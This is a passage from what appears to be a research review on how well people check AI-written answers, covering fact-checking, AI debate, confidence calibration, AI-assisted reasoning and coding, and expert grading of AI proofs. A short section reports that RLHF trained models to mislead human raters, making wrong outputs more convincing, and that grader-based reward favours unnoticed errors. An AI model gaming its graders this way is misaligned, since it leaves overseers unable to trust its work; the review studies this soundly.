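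The freelancers' scores were very similar. Among those without the list, the standard deviation was only four points, or about two questions. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored exactly 75%. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but the comparison suggests that seeing the AI's answers brought the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's.

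A person who reaches 73% accuracy without the AI can serve as a check on it, but once she has read the AI's answer, her agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. If her errors were independent of the AI's, the two would agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. A second review of the other 38% would cover 73% of the AI's wrong answers. In practice, their errors will overlap, so the benefit will be smaller.

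Experience in medicine, law or constructed languages made no detectable difference to the probability that participants assigned to the right answer. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because few participants had any. Of the 116 people, including the ten without AI, only 16 had medical experience, ten had legal experience and three had learned a constructed language. The analysis also averaged over all the questions, so a doctor's results on Lojban and law would dilute any advantage she had on the surgery questions. Specialists marking AI-written proofs in their own field are a fairer test.

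### When checking should raise confidence

It is often reasonable to be surer of an answer after checking it. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time and a grader looks up the claims in its answers. Almost all the right answers survive her check, but so do most of the wrong ones, because a wrong answer can consist mainly of true statements. Out of 1,000 answers, she might get this result:

| | Survives the check | Fails the check |
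|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 30 |
| Wrong | 200 | 50 |

If she accepts the answers that pass her check and rejects the rest, she is right 77% of the time, only two points better than if she hadn't checked. Of the answers that pass, 78% are right, so her confidence in them should rise from 75% to 78%. But if, like the mathematician who overrated her own detection rate, she thinks she catches 70% of wrong answers when she actually catches 20%, she will be about 91% sure of every answer that passes.

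A grader who knew her real detection rate would not become more confident on average after checking. Her confidence would rise from 75% to 78% for the 920 answers that passed her check and fall to 38% for the 80 that failed, so the average would stay at 75%. Her average confidence in the wrong answers alone would fall to about 70%. So when people become more confident in wrong answers after checking them, as the freelancers did, they are probably overestimating how well their checks catch errors.

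The freelancers could also have started out too sceptical. They knew only that the AI was right "most of the time", which might mean 60%. Someone who began with 60% confidence in each answer and kept finding the AI's claims to be true would be justified in moving towards 75%, and she would do so for the wrong answers too. This may account for part of the rise.

Checking can also make confidence more informative without changing accuracy. Recchia and colleagues scored people as correct if they gave the right answer more than a 50% chance, so moving from 70% to 90% on a right answer did not change the score. In both experiments, the odds people gave the AI's answer rose about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Their confidence was therefore somewhat useful for routing, even though they were no more accurate than the AI.

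A check is more useful if a wrong answer would fail it. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The two options began with the same words and differed in a single verb. GPT-4's answer translated each part and listed things to look up, including both verbs and the shared opening. Looking up the verbs could settle the question, but confirming the opening would only make the answer look more reliable, since it was the same in both options.

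### What models know and what readers think they know

An AI system's written answer can leave out uncertainty that shows in the model's internal probabilities. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to their own answers with the confidence of people who read those answers with an explanation. Readers overestimated how often the models were right, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made readers more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

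Displaying a confidence figure next to the answer may not work as well, because people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about such displays. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had a small effect on how accurate an answer seemed, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

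Training can widen the gap between how good an answer looks and how good it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that human raters would approve. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge computer programs and answers to questions about long texts, which models had written before and after this training. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs.

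Those models are old now, but the incentive remains wherever a model's reward depends on a grader's verdict. A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so training favours errors that graders don't notice. A grader who learned what share of an earlier model's errors she catches may therefore overestimate the share she will catch from a later model.

### Articles, passages and explanations

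Someone checking an AI system's answer can read the whole source, a few relevant passages, or another AI system's account of whether the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options in a study of 162 members of the public. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it recommended, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the same model to write plausible mistakes.

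The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
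| Accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

Average accuracy and confidence were about the same in all three groups, but people who read AI explanations missed more than twice as many errors as the others. Their overall accuracy kept up because they accepted nearly all the right answers. If wrong answers were rarer, their accuracy would be even higher, yet they might miss a larger share of the errors, as people do with rare targets.

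Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Participants were therefore fairly reasonable to trust what looked like an independent check. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, which probably helped participants catch some errors. Explanations from a model instructed to look for errors might have worked much better.

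People checked simple facts, such as a location, about equally accurately with all three kinds of help, but for lists and summaries they did better with the full article than with the AI explanation. Three passages may leave out something that a summary depends on, which could explain why people given passages rejected more right answers.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

A good justification should make a right answer easier to accept and a wrong one easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this "error verifiability" and propose a way to measure it. One rater sees only the question and the answer and judges whether the answer is right. Another, who may be the same person or model, also sees the justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups:

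- right answers that the first rater accepted
- right answers that she rejected
- wrong answers that she accepted
- wrong answers that she rejected

The score is the average, across the four groups, of the share of answers that the second rater judged correctly. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, so her average is 0.5, which is no better than chance. She would get the same score even if the model were right 90% of the time, which would make her accuracy 90%.

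Zhu and colleagues mostly used AI raters. They followed two open models through several stages of training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 points on one set of problems, but verifiability changed little. Preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that raters prefer, made some errors harder to catch. Among one model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had fooled the first rater, the second rater caught 72% before preference training and 60% after it.

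More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because raters caught fewer of their wrong answers. This may partly be a selection effect, since stronger models avoid the obvious mistakes that weak models make and are left with only subtle ones. Sorting answers by the first rater's verdict accounts for only some of this difference in difficulty. The cause hardly matters to a person checking the answers, who has to deal with the remaining errors either way.

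The researchers also had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 84% of the time without the justification and 81% with it. This gives no evidence that justifications help people who can already work on the problem themselves, though there were too few students to conclude that justifications do harm.

Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help the AI raters, and neither did making the model's least confident answers sound unsure. Steyvers and colleagues had better results from changing the wording to match the model's confidence, but they measured how sure human readers were, while Zhu and colleagues scored yes-or-no verdicts by other models.

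Two ways of adding new information did raise the score for all three models tested, by between 0.02 and 0.09. For mathematics, the researchers compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they differed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the ones that were false or that it couldn't verify. The second method needs a model that can already identify the false claims, so it can't help with questions that are too hard for every available model.

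### Two AI systems arguing

Another way to give a grader new information is to have a second AI system argue for the opposite answer. This method is called debate, and its supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested it on 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. They judged claims about the disease after either a debate between two AI systems or a discussion with a single AI adviser. The researchers picked the adviser's side at random, so the adviser was wrong about half the time.

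Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and went from 61% to 60% with the single adviser. The published counts imply that people ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of the sessions where it was wrong. About half of the people who had the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

People were overconfident under both methods, but less so with debate. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. Someone who stated 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did with the single adviser.

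*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast on less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the two shown below, people chose between two statements before and after reading AI arguments. The last two rows are calculated from the percentages.

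| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Accuracy before and after | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |
| Mean confidence before and after (0 to 100) | 57, 73 | 58, 68 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |

With a single adviser, people became much more confident and slightly less accurate. They were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. With debate, they corrected about a third of their wrong answers and kept nearly all of their right ones.

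The 16-point gain from debate is probably too high, since the group happened to start below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. In two other experiments, participants read debates on the same kind of question before discussing them. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after reading the debate. The researchers also wrote the statements and didn't have experts verify them, so a few "wrong" verdicts could have been defensible.

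A single adviser that argues for a random side is also easy to beat. In normal use, an AI system gives the answer it rates most likely, as GPT-4 did for the freelancers. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which such a method had beaten an adviser that does this, with human judges and a modern model. Even a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, did better than people here. Carro and colleagues used it as a judge, and it was right about 85% of the time before it read any arguments. Reading the debate lowered its accuracy to 79%. Debate is meant for questions on which people can't simply trust a model's answer, and these experiments can only imitate that situation.

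### Confidence and votes after a debate

After reading a debate, people were right more often when they were highly confident. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from people who had read debates and found that 61% were right overall. Of the verdicts given with at least 75 points of confidence, 74% were right, as were 75% of those with at least 85. Verdicts with at least 85 points made up 28% of the total, and the others were right about 56% of the time.

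An editor who rechecked only the verdicts with confidence ratings below 85 would recheck 72% of all verdicts and cover 82% of the wrong ones, only 1.1 times as many as if the editor had picked the same number at random. Dividing the verdicts at 85 gives an AUROC of about 0.58, slightly lower than for the pathologists who wanted a second opinion. A quarter of the verdicts the editor didn't recheck would be wrong, although the people who gave them were at least 85% sure, if we read their ratings as probabilities.

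Combining verdicts helped more. The researchers formed 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote gave the right answer in 43% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. But that is a difference of only two groups, 47 against 45, and Koriat's experiments suggest that weighting by confidence could reduce accuracy on misleading questions.

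Letting people talk to each other did not make them more accurate. In one experiment, participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Among the 50 participants who started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, accuracy stayed at 48%, while mean confidence rose from 63 to 68.

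## People judging work they did with AI help

People who solve a problem or write a program with a chatbot have to judge work that is partly their own, whereas fact-checkers judge answers written by someone else. When they hand the work in, they are in effect passing it. AI help could make them overconfident, either because they trust the chatbot too much or because they mistake its abilities for their own.

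### Twenty logic problems with a chatbot

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). A ChatGPT window running GPT-4o was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before they answered. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

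On average, participants working with AI help got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score.

When asked how they had used the chatbot, 145 of the 246 participants described relying on its answers with little or no questioning. About three-quarters of all the messages repeated the text of the problem. GPT-4o working alone averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people using it. Recchia's freelancers had also failed to beat the AI they were checking.

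### What the comparison groups can support

The first study had no group without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided in an earlier study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They then ran a second study with its own unaided group and offered everyone in it a small bonus for accurate estimates.

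| | Score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Jansen and colleagues, no AI (3,543) | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, no AI (207) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The outside group is a good enough comparison to show that ChatGPT raised scores, since the second study found almost the same gain, but it can't show that ChatGPT made people more overconfident. The two unaided groups had nearly equal scores, yet their estimates differed by almost three points. They were recruited from different sites several years apart, and only one had been promised a bonus. Any of these differences could also explain why the first ChatGPT group overestimated more than Jansen's participants did. When the researchers recruited both the aided and unaided groups themselves,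 the two groups overestimated by about the same amount.

The second study's comparison also has a weakness. The researchers started with 250 people in each group but excluded 43 from the unaided group and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the unaided people who remained may have been unusually conscientious.

Under the hard-easy effect, overconfidence should shrink when a task gets easier, as it did for Panko's groups of three. AI help could therefore have inflated people's confidence even if they overestimated their scores by the same amount with and without it. In the second study here, ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 points and the average estimate by 3.5, so the overestimate barely changed.

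Overconfidence did shrink with AI help in the ratings of individual answers, from 27 points to 18, if we treat the ratings as percentages. Average confidence was about 75% without ChatGPT, when 49% of the answers were right, and about 85% with it, when 67% were right. The two measures differ because the unaided participants' overall estimate was 13.6, lower than the 15 or so their ratings implied, while the ChatGPT users' overall estimate matched their ratings. Whether AI help increased overconfidence, relative to what we would expect, depends on whether the researchers asked for an overall estimate or for ratings of individual answers.

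People's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well with ChatGPT (average AUROC 0.62) and without it (0.61). Pathologists deciding whether they wanted a second opinion did about as well. The bonus did not help in either group. By contrast, physicians using RaDaR were more likely to be highly confident in their wrong diagnoses than physicians without it.

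### Misjudging the chatbot

People in the first study also estimated, before and after the task, how many problems they and ChatGPT would each have solved alone.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | about 9.5 (other people) |

(A few people seem to have entered impossible scores above 20 for ChatGPT. But the participants who scored exactly 14, whose answers show no sign of this, also gave an average of 17.7 afterwards.)

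Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points, and thought it would have done slightly better alone than they had done with it. Someone who believes ChatGPT gets 17 or 18 problems right, and mostly copies its answers, will expect to score about 17. Much of participants' overestimate of their own scores therefore seems to come from overestimating ChatGPT. They also overestimated their own ability, but that estimate did not change after they solved 20 problems with AI help.

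*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when people estimated time instead of correctness. They predicted that simple tasks would take them 99 seconds unaided, close to the actual 94. With AI, they expected the tasks to take 43 seconds, but they took 86.

The overestimate of about four points applies to GPT-4o and these 20 problems. It could disappear or even reverse with a better chatbot, so we can't treat it as a general effect of AI help. GPT-4o got about a third of the problems wrong. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that a language model has since answered every question correctly on an officially released LSAT. Someone who copied that model's answers to these 20 problems would probably score close to 20, so an estimate of 17 would be too low.

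### People who know more about AI

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores on the task more, because they gave higher estimates but did not score higher. The correlation between claimed technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second.

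These correlations are small. Technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. In the second study, people with more technical understanding also tended to have lower AUROC (a correlation of −0.21), but in the first, that correlation was weaker and not significant. Each person's AUROC came from only 20 answers, so it was very noisy in both studies.

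In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people interact well with AI systems. This is plausible, since someone can know how a language model works without knowing which logic problems it gets wrong. But participants rated their own AI literacy, and people who generally think highly of themselves may give high estimates of both their literacy and their test scores. The researchers did not give the literacy questionnaire to the unaided group, so they could not check whether people who rate their literacy highly also overestimate their scores without AI.

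### The Dunning–Kruger effect with AI

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst at a task overestimate their performance the most. The usual explanation is that they lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes. But the pattern could also arise if everyone were equally good at recognising mistakes. If everyone starts by expecting an average score and adjusts only partly for how the test seemed to go, low scorers will overestimate their scores and high scorers will underestimate theirs.

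Jansen and colleagues built a mathematical model of each explanation and compared the models on their large sample. The model in which low scorers were worse at recognising mistakes fitted better. In the best-fitting version for logical reasoning, someone who got every answer wrong would be guessing whether each one was right, and someone who got every answer right would still misjudge about 35% of them.

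Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect vanished with AI help. In their first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, but their statistical model could explain this difference by an upward bias shared by everyone, without assuming that low scorers had less insight. For people working without AI, a shared bias was not enough to explain the difference between low and high scorers.

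The Dunning–Kruger effect probably disappeared because scores no longer measured people's own skill very well. People who would have scored 6 and 14 unaided might both score about 13 by copying the same chatbot, and any difference between their scores would depend on which of its answers they happened to reject. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they had done. The missing Dunning–Kruger effect is therefore not evidence that weak reasoners had become better at recognising mistakes.

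### Output, understanding and self-assessment

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, builds on these results to argue more broadly that AI can make a novice's work a poor guide to her understanding. An essay she writes without AI usually reads like a novice's, so its quality is a fair guide to how much she understands. With AI, she can produce an essay that looks like an expert's while understanding no more than before. If she judges herself by the essay, her opinion of her ability will rise along with its quality. Koch thinks people miss this change when they say that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect by making beginners overconfident faster.

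Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling" and defines it by three changes:

- The quality of the output improves much more than the person's understanding.
- Her assessment of herself rises about as much as the output improves.
- Her calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

In the Dunning–Kruger effect, a person overlooks her mistakes because she knows too little, so learning more should help. Decoupling can affect skilled people too, because it comes from relying on a misleading clue. As a remedy, Koch proposes giving people information about their ability that doesn't come from the AI-assisted work, for example by having them solve a new problem alone. Koch also predicts that AI explanations will help when they show where a person's reasoning differs from the AI system's, but will mostly raise confidence when they are merely fluent.

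The argument contains no new data, and the experiments behind it each tested only part of it. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand students, Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. This supports the claim that better output does not always mean better understanding. Fernandes and colleagues measured output and self-assessment but did not test what people could do alone afterwards.

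Koch also writes that the gap between actual and estimated performance widened with AI. It did in the first study, which used an outside comparison group, but not in the second. The second study does fit the claim that self-assessment rises as much as output, but it doesn't show that people credited themselves with the chatbot's ability. The researchers had asked participants how many problems they solved "using the AI", so a higher estimate was appropriate. When the first study asked people what they could have done alone, their answer was the same after using ChatGPT as before.

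Other evidence supports Koch here. In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, which Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and the change lasted after they stopped using the system. So seeing an AI's confidence may affect people's confidence in their unaided judgment, even though 40 minutes with ChatGPT had no such effect for logic problems.

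### Practising with AI, then working alone

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues measured all the parts of Koch's argument in one experiment (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). In August 2026, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. Of these four, one group also received feedback on how they used the assistant, one earned points for using it less, and one had both.

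After practising, participants predicted their test score, and they rated their confidence after each test question. The table compares the group without AI with the group that had only the AI assistant. The predictions are calculated from the published averages.

| | Practised without AI | Practised with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct during practice | 68% | 77% |
| Predicted for the test | about 50% | about 53% |
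| Correct on the test | 65% | 62% |
| AUROC on the test | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Output rose during practice but test performance did not improve, as Koch would predict. But people with the assistant expected only slightly higher test scores than the others did, not 77%, and they still underestimated themselves.

All four groups with the assistant underestimated their scores less than the group without it. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference across the five groups (*p* = 0.22), though an unplanned test of only the two groups in the table would be just significant. Practising with AI may therefore have made people a little more confident relative to their performance, which would have improved their calibration because they were underconfident to begin with.

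The difference in AUROC was not significant either, but the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. AUROC can be calculated only for people with at least one right answer and one wrong one, so the researchers left out the 43% of participants who got all six questions right or all six wrong. The remaining participants' AUROCs varied widely, as expected with six answers each. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.14 after practising with AI to a rise of about 0.04.

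These results do not conflict with those of Fernandes and colleagues, because the people solving logic problems judged answers they had reached with a chatbot, while the people doing fractions judged answers they had worked out alone. The fractions group had also seen the correct solution after each of ten practice problems, so they could learn how good they were. They could check a fraction sum by working it again, which is harder to do with a logic problem. They also used AI much less. Nearly a third of those with only the assistant never used it, and on average they asked for the full answer to 18% of the problems.

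Koch expects decoupling to be weaker when people get independent information about their ability, so underestimation in this experiment doesn't refute the argument. But a theory that allows for both overconfidence and underconfidence is hard to test unless it predicts which will occur. A stronger test would withhold the solutions from some participants and see whether their predictions for the unaided test rose with their AI-assisted results.

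The feedback on how people used the assistant reduced requests for full answers and improved test scores, but it did not significantly change AUROC or the accuracy of people's predictions. A message such as "the working was produced for you" may make people practise more without helping them judge which answers are wrong.

### Code that works but is not secure

Insecure code can mislead programmers because it often runs perfectly. For example, a programmer can set up an encrypted connection that accepts any security certificate. The program will connect to the server and pass an ordinary test, but an attacker can impersonate the server and read everything. Seeing the program work therefore gives her almost no evidence that it is secure.

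An early experiment suggested that AI help made programmers less careful and more confident. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked 47 people, mostly students, to write short programs for tasks such as encrypting a message or adding a name to a database. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Those 33 wrote insecure solutions more often than the other 14 on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

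This result is worse than that of the logic experiments, where AI raised both confidence and accuracy. Here, confidence rose but accuracy fell. However, the group without AI was very small, and Codex is now long out of date.

Other experiments have not consistently found that assistants make code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and found that Codex made the code more correct and increased serious security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals, and found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and had no significant effect on the simpler one. These results don't show how secure the programmers thought their code was.

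Mousavi and colleagues measured both confidence and accuracy among 44 professional developers. Each developer wrote one program with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o and another without Copilot. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Half the developers used Copilot for each task, so the researchers could separate its effect from the difficulty of the task. The researchers told the developers beforehand that the code would be checked for security, and afterwards asked whether they thought they had solved each task securely.

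Copilot helped the developers write working code, especially on the harder Gmail task, but did not make the code significantly more secure. None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, yet most developers thought theirs was, and using Copilot made no significant difference to that belief. The evidence that AI help makes programmers more confident in insecure code therefore comes mainly from Perry's small experiment. There is stronger evidence that programmers are overconfident about security with or without AI.

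Because every solution had a flaw, the experiment can't show whether developers were less confident in insecure code than in secure code. Getting secure solutions to compare would require easier tasks or a better assistant. Either change would probably also affect how often developers are overconfident, so we can learn little from these results about the newer AI agents that now write whole programs.

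Only two of the 44 developers mentioned security, the problem they were overlooking, in their messages to Copilot. When the researchers later tried prompts that asked specifically about security, Copilot corrected some of the flaws, but not all. Developers who were already sure their code was secure had little reason to try such a prompt.

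## Experts grading AI answers in mathematics and science

Since 2025, several research teams have had experts grade AI-written proofs, a task much like checking a twelve-page solution for an editor. One team also let its graders record their doubts.

### How often judges flagged a doubt

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 AI-written proofs for competition problems. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason, but could also flag a verdict as uncertain or decline to grade the proof. The judges marked 43% of the proofs correct and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain.

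A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs and disagreed with the first judge on 9.6% of that subset. This is more than three times the rate at which judges flagged a doubt.

When two judges disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them must be wrong. In every 100 proofs that two judges graded, there were 9.6 disagreements, so at least 9.6 of the 200 verdicts, or 4.8%, were wrong. The judges could also both have been wrong about the same proof. To allow for this, Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that judges make mistakes independently and all have the same error rate *e*, which gives

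0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If the two judges err independently, their 90.4% agreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time and that both are wrong on only one proof in 400. But if both were wrong on five proofs in every 100, they could still agree 90.4% of the time, with an error rate of nearly 10%. The 5% estimate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that fits the data.

If judges flagged these proofs as rarely as the others, most of their doubts could have been justified, but more than a third of the wrong verdicts would still have had no flag, even if every flagged verdict was wrong. An editor who sent only flagged proofs for a second review would miss those errors.

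However, the gap does not show that the judges were overconfident. A well-calibrated judge who is 95% sure of every verdict might reasonably flag nothing, since the flag was meant for borderline cases. The published figures also don't show how well the flags picked out errors, because they don't give separate agreement rates for flagged and unflagged proofs. Judges who declined to grade a proof may also have had doubts that are not counted in the 3%.

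### From disagreements to missed errors

Judges can disagree because one missed an error, one rejected a sound proof, or they had different standards. They were instructed to accept a proof that would earn at least five of seven points in a competition. They were to forgive a small computational slip but reject a proof in which a difficult step was called trivial. Two judges could notice the same gap and disagree about whether it was serious enough to reject the proof.

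A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one judge had overlooked. The disagreements can therefore be used to estimate how often a proof marked correct contained a missed error. Suppose that judges never rejected a sound proof, so that every disagreement came from a missed error, and that they missed errors independently. As before, *p* is the share of proofs that are flawed and *d* is the detection rate. A judge rejects a proof with probability *pd*, which is 0.57. Exactly one of two judges finds the error with probability 2*pd*(1 − *d*), which is 0.096. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 2(1 − *d*) = 0.168, so *d* is about 0.92 and *p* about 0.62.

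With these values, the formula for remaining errors gives 12%. A judge who was wrong in only 5% of her verdicts would be wrong in about one in eight of her pass verdicts, because all her mistakes would be passes. The true figure is lower if some of the disagreements had other causes, and higher if judges tended to miss the same errors.

### Whether AI summaries biased the judges

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them an AI-written summary of each proof. The summaries came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had also written many of the proofs. Each summary listed up to four possible problems but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

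To test for bias, the researchers asked o4-mini for its own verdicts and compared how often the judges agreed with them before and after the summaries appeared. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

The test is reassuring because the judges would probably have agreed with o4-mini more often if they had trusted it too much. But they would probably also have done so if the summaries had helped them find real errors, so the result does not support their impression that they had become more accurate. The test was also a comparison over time, not a randomised experiment, and the researchers kept adjusting the mix of problems during the project.

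The test also can't show what happened to errors that the summary left out. A judge who has dealt with four listed problems may feel she has checked the proof thoroughly and stop looking, as proofreaders do after finding an easy typo. Two judges who read the same summary may both miss the same unlisted error, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate. Researchers could test this by planting errors in proofs, listing only some of them in the summaries, and showing the summaries to a random half of the judges.

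### What other sets of graded proofs recorded

Other teams recorded even less about how sure their graders were. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level questions and then grade AI answers to them. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts grade 435 proofs as a test set for ProofGrader, an automatic grader.

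| | Scale | Double grading | Agreement | Record of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | About 10% of proofs | 90.4% | Optional flag |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3 | Answers to 18 questions | 56.2% exact, 89.6% within one point | "Not Sure" option, but not for the score |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7 | 41% of proofs | 87.5% within one point | None described |

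The agreement figures are not comparable because the scales differ. On a scale from 0 to 3, two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

Schmitt and colleagues also asked graders eight more specific questions, such as whether the answer contained faulty logic or invented facts. Graders could answer "Not Sure" to these, but had to give an overall score. Even after the researchers excluded the "Not Sure" answers, graders agreed only 67% of the time about whether the logic was faulty, compared with 94% about whether the final result was correct.

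Some disagreements about the score arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem cited by the AI system existed, and so marked a sound answer wrong. Schmitt and colleagues expect this to be rarer among the main graders, who wrote the questions and know the literature better. But a question's author usually also wrote the sample solution, so any misunderstanding she has can affect both the solution and her grading.

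Ma and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, which produces a single score but doesn't show whether the graders who changed their minds had been unsure at first. Their experts also worked from marking schemes written by an AI model, and judged about 85% of those schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

The largest collection of scores on this finer scale has no confidence ratings either. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts grade AI-written proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and released 1,000 of the grades. Each grade, from 0 to 7, comes with only the problem and the proposed solution, so the data can't show whether the experts were less sure of the grades they got wrong.

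Confidence ratings would be especially useful here because AI-written proofs can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Schmitt and colleagues report that models often made just one false assumption and presented it confidently, for instance as a "well-known result". Sometimes different models took the same invalid shortcut, so a grader who compared their answers might mistake the agreement for confirmation. In physics, according to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), experts often have to work through a solution in detail before they can spot the errors. A grader who only reads a solution may therefore have little basis for confidence.

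### When the reference answer is wrong

Many science benchmarks grade only the AI system's final answer, not its argument. They compare that answer with a reference answer that experts have approved, so the grading depends on those experts having been right.

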